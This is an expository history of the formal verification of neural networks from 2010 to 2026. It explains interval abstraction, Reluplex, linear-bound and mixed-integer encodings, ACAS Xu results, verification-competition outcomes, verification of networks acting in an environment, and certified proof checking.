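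### The network as a program

Lomuscio and Maganti called networks "intrinsically different" from the programs and finite-state models that earlier researchers had verified. A strong objection is that a trained network runs on a computer as a program. Bollig concedes that it is not a program in the usual sense, since no programmer wrote it, but points out that it follows precise instructions, so formal verification is possible in principle.

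In some ways, a feed-forward network is easier to verify than an ordinary program. It has no threads and therefore no interleavings, and it always stops because its loops run a fixed number of times. With 32-bit numbers, it also has finitely many possible inputs, so the result that no tool can decide correctness for every program does not rule out deciding it for such a network.

Manino and colleagues tested how well this argument holds in practice. They collected 912 C programs containing networks or parts of networks, each with a property to check. They had established whether each property held or taken the answer from earlier work. They ran eight leading program verifiers on the programs, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per program. The table gives the average results.

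| What the program contains | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A single layer | 42% | 4% |
| An activation function | 25% | 16% |
| A mathematical function | 16% | 14% |
| A network built for the tests (four types) | 6 to 10% | 0 to 4% |
| A controller trained by trial and error | 3% | 0% |
| A network that estimates probabilities | 0% | 0% |

The verifiers gave correct verdicts in 11% of cases, wrong verdicts in 3%, and no answer in the rest. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, but one verifier, PeSCo, declared ten unsafe programs safe. The best verifier that made no mistakes was ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop. It solved 162 of the 912 problems. For one type of network with two hidden layers, it solved 16 of 108 problems, and ten of those 16 involved the smallest networks, with four neurons per layer.

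The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but made ten mistakes. The 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114 problems. By contrast, Manino and colleagues note that specialised network verifiers can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million neurons.

Program verifiers solve a harder problem, so the comparison is not entirely fair to them. Most network verifiers treat numbers as exact, whereas a program verifier has to account for the computer's rounding. Manino and colleagues illustrate this with the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, the function never falls as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x.

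Such errors are tiny, but they can add up over many operations, and researchers have used them to construct counterexamples to properties that network verifiers had proved. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a tool verifies and the code that runs. Rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and ONNX, the file format most network verifiers use, does not specify that order. A proof about a network is therefore usually a proof about a model with exact numbers and, like other proofs about models, may not hold for the code that runs.

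The objection is right in principle, and the main obstacles were scale and specification. The on/off patterns cause much of the scale problem, which better algorithms can reduce. Better algorithms cannot define a pedestrian, so specification is the more lasting obstacle for networks that interpret images, though not for many controllers. The number of inputs and the smooth activation functions are not general reasons, because sound methods can handle both. The weights' lack of meaning mattered mostly because so much earlier work, including the model of Remote Agent's executive, had depended on people simplifying the system by hand. Code coverage fails because a network's behavior is determined almost entirely by its stored data rather than its code.

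Cordeiro and colleagues write that people commonly see networks as programs that emerge from data, in contrast to programs that implement a known algorithm. They consider this contrast too sharp, because a network cannot learn even robustness from examples alone. Robustness concerns every input near an example, including inputs not in the training data, so somebody has to state it separately. This is still clumsy in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such properties, where the one-line formula for robustness takes a couple of thousand lines for a single small image.

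## The first verification methods for neural networks, 2010 to 2017

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published a method for proving that a trained network's output always stays within a given range. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls their paper the seminal contribution to the field. Pulina and Tacchella applied abstraction and refinement, which came from program verification, to a network with three hidden neurons. By the end of 2017, other methods could handle networks with hundreds of ReLU neurons.

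### Intervals in place of a curve

Pulina and Tacchella used networks with sigmoid neurons. They wrote each neuron's weighted sum as a linear equation but replaced the sigmoid curve with a series of output intervals, such as 0.5 to 0.73 for sums between 0 and 1. Dividing the sums into narrower ranges makes the approximation more accurate. For sums between 0 and 0.5, the output must lie between 0.5 and 0.62.

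The real output always lies inside the interval, so the abstraction is sound. Pulina and Tacchella used a solver called HySAT to look for a violation, in a loop:

1. If HySAT finds no violation in the abstract network, the real network is safe.
2. If it finds one, the tool runs the real network on the same input. If that output is also outside the range, the network is unsafe.
3. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. The tool makes the intervals narrower and starts again.

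The review *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* points out that the paper's method differs from the usual refinement of programs. A spurious counterexample only triggers another round of refinement, and a fixed parameter determines how much the intervals narrow.

Pulina and Tacchella also added the spurious counterexamples to the training data, because a weak spot in the abstract network might indicate one in the real network. After retraining, the network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range.

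### A false alarm on a small network

Intervals cause false alarms when they lose the connections between neurons. Take an invented network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the network's output must never exceed 0.6. The first neuron's sum lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. These ranges only show that the network's output lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

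The result is a false alarm that the output could exceed 0.6. That would require a high output from the first neuron and a low one from the second, but both neurons turn on at x = 0.5 and rise together.

One remedy is to divide the range of x into equal pieces and calculate the intervals for each piece separately:

| Pieces | Highest output that the intervals allow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
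| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.625 |
| 16 | 0.5625 |

Sixteen pieces are enough to rule out 0.6. The other remedy is to treat each combination of on and off neurons as a separate case. If x is at most 0.5, both neurons are off and the output is 0. If x is larger, both are on and the output is (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. Together, the two cases give the exact output range, 0 to 0.5.

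Larger networks can have far too many on/off patterns for this, so much of the 2017 work on ReLU networks aimed to avoid most of the splits.

### The robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella tested their method on a network that predicted the position of an industrial robot's hand from the angles of its six joints. The network had three hidden neurons and learned from 141 examples. Their method proved that the network never predicted an unsafe position for any set of angles, which safe positions in all the examples would not have guaranteed.

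The proof covered every input in a continuous range, but it is modest evidence that the method was useful. The review notes that the task does not need a network, because simple geometry gives the hand's position from the joint angles. It adds that a line of code could keep any network's output within a fixed range. The second point is a fair criticism of the property, although such code would not correct a wrong prediction. Repairing the network required retraining it repeatedly, which is impractical for networks that take days to train.

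In later work, Pulina and Tacchella studied a network that predicted the forces in a robot's joints from their positions and velocities, a calculation that is much harder to do by hand. They also studied "local safety", which roughly means that an input close to a training example gives an output close to that example's output. In *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2011), they compared several SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers with theories such as arithmetic.

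The networks these methods could verify remained tiny. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote that earlier specialised tools could handle at most one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) puts the limit at fewer than ten neurons.

### Adversarial examples

A fixed output range is not a very useful property to verify for a network that classifies images. A more useful one came from *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that imperceptible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. The altered images are known as adversarial examples.

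In lecture slides, Kwiatkowska credits them with pointwise robustness, meaning robustness around one chosen input. Local safety was a similar idea, but adversarial examples now gave researchers a practical reason to prove such properties. Searching for adversarial examples is a form of testing, so it cannot prove that there are none.

Osbert Bastani and colleagues used linear programming to look for adversarial examples in 2016. A linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities, usually with a quantity to maximise or minimise, and computers can solve very large ones. To avoid splitting into cases, Bastani and colleagues searched only regions in which no neuron switches on or off, such as the inputs between 0.6 and 0.7 in the invented network. The method is fast, but it misses any adversarial example outside the region searched.

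In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) wanted to search the whole neighbourhood of an image. They considered changes, such as scratches or different lighting, that would not alter the class a person would give the image. Since a neighbourhood contains infinitely many images, they replaced it with a finite set and searched that set exhaustively with the SMT solver Z3. They extended the search from the input into the hidden layers, under conditions that ensure robustness in a deeper layer implies robustness in the layers before it.

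According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, the method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if there is one, and it worked on VGG16, a large image classifier. But an exhaustive search of a finite set does not by itself show how the network classifies the images in between. Later researchers used a Lipschitz constant to justify the step size, much as Zakrzewski had done for networks that replaced look-up tables.

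### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues at Stanford University developed a method for whole ReLU networks that was not restricted to small regions. They started from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method gives every variable a value, then repeatedly changes values that break a constraint until all the constraints hold or it can show that they cannot all hold together.

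The simplex method cannot express max(x, 0). An ordinary SMT solver can, by treating each neuron as either on or off, but it may then have to try every combination of on and off neurons. Reluplex instead gives each neuron one variable for its sum and another for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(sum, 0). It then repairs these violations in the same way as other broken constraints.

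In a slightly simplified version of an example from the paper, the input x is between 0 and 1. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. The question is whether the result can be between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

| Repair | x | Sum 1 | Output 1 | Sum 2 | Output 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the result into its range | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
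| Make the two outputs add up to the result | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make output 1 equal ReLU(sum 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make sum 1 equal x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make sum 2 equal −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every constraint now holds, so the answer is yes, with x = 0.5. Reluplex never had to guess whether a neuron was on.

Reluplex guesses whether a neuron is on or off only after repairing it five times. Each guess can also settle other neurons. In the invented network f, if the first neuron is off, then x is at most 0.5, so the second neuron must be off too and needs no guess. On the aircraft networks described below, guessing for about 10% of the neurons often settled all the rest. When a guess leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which earlier guess caused it and can undo several guesses at once.

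### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Turning a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network is one way to see why. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

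Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "p or q or not r" is false only if p and q are 0 and r is 1. One neuron can detect this:

ReLU(r − p − q)

The neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per clause, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when all the clauses are true.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, so a second output has to exclude them. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these expressions over all the variables, so it is 0 only if none of the variables is a fraction. The 3-SAT problem therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

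This result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 tools in the competition solved all of them.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original look-up table needed more than 2 gigabytes, a problem for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs described the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, with the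 lowest score marking the best advice.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out errors between the tested cases.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and Yices and MathSat answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, answered three in about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. This is good evidence that handling ReLU directly helped, though there were only eight questions and none required proving that no solution exists.

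They then checked ten more realistic properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice in a similar situation | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
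| Never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | both proved for 42 | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| Never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | no answer for 1 | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | false for 1 | 11 hours |

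The remaining three properties held for the one network on which each was tested, and took between 5.5 and 50 hours to prove.

The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the other aircraft is far away. The specification was wrong, as it was for one of the garbage-collecting robots' properties.

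Rounding errors could also make the proofs wrong. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error was above 10^−6. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

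### Straight lines around ReLU

Rüdiger Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) reduced the number of splits in another way. It put linear bounds on the whole network's behavior before deciding which neurons were on. For example, if a neuron's sum lies between −1 and 1, its output is at least 0 and at least the sum, and at most (sum + 1)/2. The last bound is the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU curve over that range.

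For the first neuron of the invented network, this line is (2x − 1 + 1)/2 = x. The network's output is therefore at most

x − ReLU(x − 0.5)

which never exceeds 0.5. This rules out an output above 0.6 without any splitting. The bounds are not exact in the other direction, where they allow outputs down to −0.25 although the true minimum is 0.

The method used a SAT solver to choose which neurons to treat as on or off when the linear bounds were not enough. It was much faster than earlier methods but still timed out on difficult properties of a network that recognised handwritten digits.

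### A mixed-integer program for a whole network

Lomuscio and Maganti translated the entire question into a form that an existing optimisation program could solve. For each neuron, let z be its weighted sum, y its output, and M a sufficiently large constant. They added a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

```
y ≥ z
y ≤ z + M·δ
y ≥ 0
y ≤ M·(1 − δ)
```

If δ is 0, the first two constraints force y to equal z, so the neuron is on. If δ is 1, the last two force y to be 0, so the neuron is off. The table shows what happens with M = 10 for sums of 1.5 and −0.5.

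| Sum z | δ = 0 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | y = 1.5 | impossible, because y would have to be at least 1.5 and at most 0 |
| −0.5 | impossible, because y would have to be −0.5 and at least 0 | y = 0 |

In each case, the only solution is the correct output of ReLU. But the constant M has to be large enough. If M were 1, a sum of 1.5 would have no solution, and the analysis could classify a dangerous output as unreachable even though the network can produce it.

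The full program contains these constraints for every neuron, and linear constraints that describe the input set I and the output set O. Lomuscio and Maganti proved that the network can produce an output in O from an input in I if and only if the program has a solution. When the network computes such an output, the values of its neurons satisfy all the constraints. Conversely, any solution describes a computation of the network that starts in I and ends in O. The method is therefore sound and complete in exact arithmetic.

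This is a mixed-integer program because some variables are restricted to 0 and 1, though researchers often call it a linear program. Linear programs can be solved efficiently, while mixed-integer programs are NP-hard in general. A translation into an ordinary linear program of similar size would have given a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

Lomuscio and Maganti used Gurobi to solve the programs. Gurobi calculates with rounded numbers, so it could miss a real solution and make an unsafe network look safe. They therefore allowed each neuron's output to differ slightly from its exact value and had Gurobi minimize the sum of these differences. They accepted a solution if the sum was at most 10^−6, or 10^−4 for networks with yes-or-no inputs. This makes a missed solution less likely, but they did not prove that rounding errors always stay within the tolerance. A reported violation is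 easier to trust because anyone can check it by running the network on the input.

### Four questions about a cart and a pole

Their main example was the cart controller with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. At each step, it scores pushing left and pushing right, then pushes the cart in the direction with the higher score. The track runs from −2.4 to 2.4, with negative positions on the left. In each of the four queries, Gurobi searched for a state in which the score for pushing right did not exceed the score for pushing left by the required margin.

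| Query | Cart's position | Cart's speed | Pole's lean | Pole's angular velocity | Margin | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5° right | 0 | 100 | none |
| 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 4° to 5° right | −0.1 to 0.1 | 100 | none |
| 3 | −2 or less | −0.2 to 0.2 | 1.5° to 2° right | −0.25 to 0.25 | 10 | none |
| 4 | −2 or less | −0.4 to 0.4 | 2° right to 1° left | 0 to 0.1 | 10 | found |

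Query 1 concerns a single state, so running the network once would have answered it. Queries 2 and 3 cover infinitely many states, and their results are proofs, setting aside possible rounding errors.

For query 4, Gurobi found a violation in less than a second. In it, the cart is at −2 and moving left at 0.4, and the pole is almost upright, leaning 0.15° to the right. Lomuscio and Maganti report that the controller pushes the cart towards the near end of the track, which seems to be the wrong direction, and they call this a bug.

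The controller certainly breaks the specification, but this does not show that it would drop the pole or run off the track. To move the cart right without dropping the pole, a controller may first have to push the cart left so that the pole tips right. Whether that push is a mistake depends on what the controller does next, but the method checks only one decision at a time.

### How far the method scaled

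Lomuscio and Maganti also tried five larger networks. Three were for other standard control problems: driving a weak car up a hill, swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up a two-jointed arm called an acrobot. The other two classified news articles and handwritten digits.

| Network | Hidden ReLU neurons | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 48 | up to 0.04 seconds |
| Mountain car | 240 | up to 0.06 seconds |
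| Pendulum | 96 | up to 0.65 seconds |
| Acrobot | 232 | 0.5 to 47 seconds |
| News articles | 512 | 40 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (last layers only) | 128 | 8.5 seconds |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of how long a query takes. The mountain car's network was slightly larger than the acrobot's, but its queries took a tiny fraction of the time. Two queries about the same acrobot network could differ almost a hundredfold in solving time. Lomuscio and Maganti attribute the slow queries to the large part of the state space that Gurobi had to search.

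The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. For the news articles, 950 of the 1,000 inputs had fixed values. In both cases, the solver searched for an input that Lomuscio and Maganti already knew existed. Proving that no such input exists requires ruling out every possibility, which is often much harder.

Lomuscio and Maganti suggested that their encoding was considerably more efficient than the one Katz and colleagues had used with Gurobi, because theirs handled more than 500 ReLU neurons and the tests by Katz and colleagues stopped at 300. But the two groups checked different questions on different networks. The network with more than 500 neurons had only one hidden layer, while the aircraft networks had six. Lomuscio and Maganti said that a proper comparison would have to wait until Katz and colleagues released all their data.

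### Were there only a few exceptions?

Lomuscio and Maganti discuss four earlier works as exceptions to the lack of methods for verifying networks: Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria, which included no verification method, and the papers by Bastani and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Katz and colleagues. Their 30 references omit Pulina and Tacchella, although *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016) had already described the pair's 2010 paper as the earliest serious attempt its author had found that used an SMT solver. The references also omit Zakrzewski, who published guaranteed error bounds in 2001.

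The list was therefore incomplete, but "few" was still fair, because even with these additions and Ehlers's method there were only a handful of approaches. Kwiatkowska also describes the subject as "little studied" in her slides.

Lomuscio and Maganti are wrong when they make the stronger claim, later in the paper, that no other approach existed for reachability analysis. Pulina and Tacchella had asked whether any permitted input could produce an output outside a safe range, which is a reachability question. The ACAS Xu properties are also reachability questions, and Lomuscio and Maganti note that their definition covers the input and output sets in those tests.

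### Old ideas and new ones

Many of the ideas came from program verification. Pulina and Tacchella adapted the refinement loop that model checkers used for programs. Reluplex's way of making guesses and undoing them came from SAT and SMT solvers. Lomuscio and Maganti took reachability from software analysis, where it helps find faults like the one in the flag program.

These methods handled neurons in a new way. Reluplex extended the simplex method to ReLU, and Ehlers found linear bounds that suited it. Robustness was also a new kind of specification for AI systems, since rule checkers and agent verifiers had dealt with rules and decisions that people could read. Mixed-integer programming was an old technique, but it came from optimisation. Temporal logic, which had been central to the work on Remote Agent and on agents, was hardly used, because a feed-forward network computes its output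 in one pass and has no later states to describe.

### The scale in 2026

The networks of 2017 are now small test cases. The July 2026 verification competition included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, based on the same ten properties. Three tools answered every question within the 116-second limit for each, whereas some of the original proofs had taken days.

The competition's main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%. Like most of the strongest tools, it calculates linear bounds for the whole network and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Ehlers's general approach was the same, but α,β-CROWN runs on graphics processors and uses much tighter bounds. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately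 basic tool that never splits, solved 1,551, although it got 14 others wrong.

Size alone is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a network. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 questions about a version of VGG16 with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). Some of these questions allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. But it solved only 123 of 200 questions about two vision transformers, image classifiers with a more complicated design but fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The organisers of that test had removed the easy questions, which explains part of the difference. α,β-CROWN also solved only 38 of 60 questions about image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust.

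The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties were true. This result may be unreliable, because the test's designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so false results could go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

Other tools made more mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts may be too low, because for most questions nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the judges accept a violation only if a tool supplies a valid counterexample. If a tool wrongly declares a network safe and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error goes undetected. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future competitions to require that every claim of safety come with a proof that a separate program could check.

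## Networks inside verified programs and agent models, 2018 to 2026

In 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti could not tell whether their cart controller's apparent mistake would do any harm, because their method examined one decision at a time. To find out, they would have needed a model of the cart and pole as well as the network. Since 2018, researchers have put networks into such models, and also into programs with machine-checked proofs. They now sometimes verify a network together with the model or program that contains it, although these combined systems are still small.

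### A network in a loop with its environment

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent and its environment as two functions. The agent is a ReLU network that maps the current state to an action, and the environment maps the state and the action to the next state. This resembles an interpreted system with a network as the agent's protocol, but the states consist of real numbers, so there are infinitely many. Bollig considers networks used as controllers particularly hard to verify, because their specifications usually combine time with arithmetic.

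The main example is a pendulum that a network is meant to keep upright by applying a turning force 20 times a second. To find out whether the pendulum can be in a bad state after n steps, the method combines n copies of the mixed-integer constraints for the network with n copies of similar constraints for the environment. Each step's output state is the next step's input. The first state must be a permitted starting state and the last must be a bad one. These constraints have a solution exactly when some permitted start leads to a bad state in n steps, and the solution lists the states and actions along the way.

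In one test, the pendulum started up to 2.8 degrees to the right, possibly still falling. Akintunde and colleagues checked whether it could lean right by at least a given angle after n steps, using four angles between 0.36 and 2.6 degrees.

| Steps | Yes-or-no variables | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 0.06 seconds |
| 2 | 492 | 0.16 to 0.26 seconds |
| 4 | 984 | 1.5 to 2.2 seconds |
| 6 | 1,476 | 17 to 20 seconds |
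| 8 | 1,968 | 77 to 150 seconds |

After enough steps, the solver proved that the pendulum could no longer lean that far to the right. A smaller angle took more steps.

The program grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time grows much faster. Each yes-or-no variable records whether a neuron is on, and every choice in one step can combine with every choice in the others. A solver can skip many combinations if it knows the range of each neuron's sum in advance, but these ranges tend to widen from step to step. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and remembers one number, z, which starts at 0:

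new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + old z)

The value of z stays at 0, because x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂. Calculating with ranges alone gives a looser bound. The first inner term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the calculation allows z to rise by 1 at every step, and the bound after three steps is 3.

Rough ranges can still remove the need for a yes-or-no variable for some neurons. Here x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the neuron that computes it doesn't need one. Hosseini and colleagues combined such shortcuts with an exact solver and tested the combined method on a simulated moon lander. For one limit on the lander's angle, checking five steps took 50 seconds, compared with 80 for Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 method and 7,972 for RNSVerify, a tool from 2019. Checking ten steps took 553 seconds with the combined method and 2,241 with the 2023 method, while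 RNSVerify gave no answer within 10,000 seconds.

However, the pendulum's equations contain a sine, which linear constraints cannot express, so Akintunde and colleagues trained further networks to approximate the curved parts. They acknowledge that any approximation error matters more as the number of steps increases. Without a guaranteed limit on this error, the proof applies only to the controller acting on the approximated pendulum.

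### Looking further ahead

For a fixed number of steps, the pendulum question is NP-complete, like the question about a network by itself. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) proved that whether a system will ever reach a certain state is undecidable, even if the environment is deterministic.

The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, out of an agent and its environment. Two real numbers store the tape, one for each side of the machine's reading head, with one digit per cell. Moving the head takes a digit off one number and puts it on the other, which piecewise-linear functions can do. A method that always answered the question could therefore decide whether any given program eventually halts, which no method can do. A finite-state model avoids this problem because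 it cannot store an unlimited tape.

The 2021 paper also covers systems in which an action can have several possible results. Checking that such a system stays safe for a fixed number of steps is coNP-complete. Checking other time-limited properties in the branching logic with A and E is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, so it is probably harder than checking safety.

The experiment used VerticalCAS, a system of nine networks, each with 100 hidden neurons, that advises pilots to climb or descend. If the aircraft is not already following the advice, the modeled pilot chooses one of three accelerations each second, so there are up to 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences of choices over ten seconds. The aircraft had to keep a vertical separation of more than 100 feet from another aircraft.

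In one violation, the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other and is descending at 22.5 feet per second. Each second, the network advises a climb, and the pilot accelerates upwards at 8.05 feet per second squared. The aircraft still loses 31.3 feet in three seconds, which leaves it 97.7 feet above the other. The two aircraft are still 22 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, so this is not a collision. When the aircraft starts with a descent of 19.5 feet per second instead, it keeps the required separation throughout the ten seconds.

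With whichever of the two encodings was faster in most cases, ten-step checks took from 0.26 seconds to more than an hour, depending on the initial rate of descent. The paper suggests that the hardest cases lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. The proofs do not cover accelerations between the three in the model, which a real pilot can also choose.

Undecidability does not rule out a proof for a particular system. Hosseini and colleagues looked for invariants, as in the proof of the repaired flag program. Their tool can start from the initial states and keep adding the states that follow. If a step adds nothing new, the system can never leave the set, so the tool only has to check that every state in the set is safe. For one cart controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, such methods proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole stays balanced forever, again with a piecewise-linear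 approximation of the physics. But the search may find no invariant, and then it does not show whether the system is safe.

### From metres to vectors

Most programs that use a network have requirements about things such as roads and speeds, while a network verifier works on lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap. For example, suppose an input is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Restricting the verifier to these two values requires splitting the problem into cases, which takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs. People therefore usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. A proof for the range covers both 0 and 1, but a violation at 0.97 is meaningless because the input never takes that value.

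*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a specification language meant to close this gap. In its example, a car must never leave a straight road 6 metres wide, despite a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A small network uses the current and previous sensor readings to change the car's sideways velocity.

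The proof needs only one fact about the network. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then

−1.25 < network(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25

We can see why this is enough by following the car for one step:

1. Let p be the car's position and q its previous position. With the same wind and no correction, the car would move by p − q again and arrive at 2p − q.
2. The network's correction is r − 2x + y, where r is between −1.25 and 1.25.
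3. The readings are x = p + e and y = q + d, where e and d are the sensor errors. Adding the correction to 2p − q leaves r − 2e + d.
4. This is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 metres from the centre. A change in the wind adds at most 1, so the car stays within 3 metres and on the road.

The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in the theorem prover Agda for every controller that satisfies the inequality.

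What remained was to show that their trained network satisfies it. The network does not receive metres, because the program first converts each reading to (reading + 4)/8. The user writes the inequality and this conversion once, in metres, and Vehicle turns them into questions for the network verifier Marabou. In the network's own inputs x₀ and x₁ and its output v, a violation means that

16x₀ − 8x₁ + v ≥ 5.25 or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + v ≤ 2.75

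with both inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. It would be easy to make a mistake in writing this by hand, and hard for anyone who knows about cars to notice it. Vehicle also exports the verified inequality to Agda, which completes the proof about the car.

The proof combines an ordinary program, a model of the road and a network. It covers an unlimited number of steps without unrolling the network, because a person found the right inequality. The methods for neural agents don't require a person to find one, but they take more computing time.

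Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and say that their approach does not easily apply to vision or language, because those tasks lack clear specifications. The Agda proof has to rely on Vehicle's report that the network passed. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network's file, so the proof stops working if somebody retrains the network, but this does not protect against a fault in Marabou.

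### Checking the verifier's answer

The organisers of the 2026 verification competition want every claim of safety to come with a proof that can be checked separately. Marabou can already produce proofs of this kind, which record every case it split the problem into and why each case is impossible.

For example, suppose a network has the output y = 2b − a, where a and b are the outputs of two ReLU neurons, and we want to know whether y can be between 4 and 5 when the inputs are between 0 and 1. Since a is at least 0, y is at most 2b. If neuron b is off, b is 0, so y is at most 0. If neuron b is on, b is at most 1 for these inputs, so y is at most 2. For each case, Marabou supplies a list of numbers by which to multiply the network's equations. Adding the results gives an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −4. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear constraints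 has no solution. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and make sure that no case is missing.

Marabou's original proof checker used rounded numbers and had not itself been proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement, Imarabou, written in a language that is also a theorem prover. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic, and the researchers proved its central steps correct, though not yet the whole checker. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, it averaged about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the old checker. They attributed much of the slowness to data structures better suited to verifying the checker than to running it quickly.

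### Ordinary code around a language model

In an agent built on a language model, the network produces text, and ordinary code stores the agent's memory, calls tools such as a browser or a payment service, and refuses actions that the agent has no permission to take. Nobody has a precise specification for everything the network might usefully write, but it is still possible to verify the surrounding code as a program while assuming nothing about the network. The proof must then hold for every text the network could produce.

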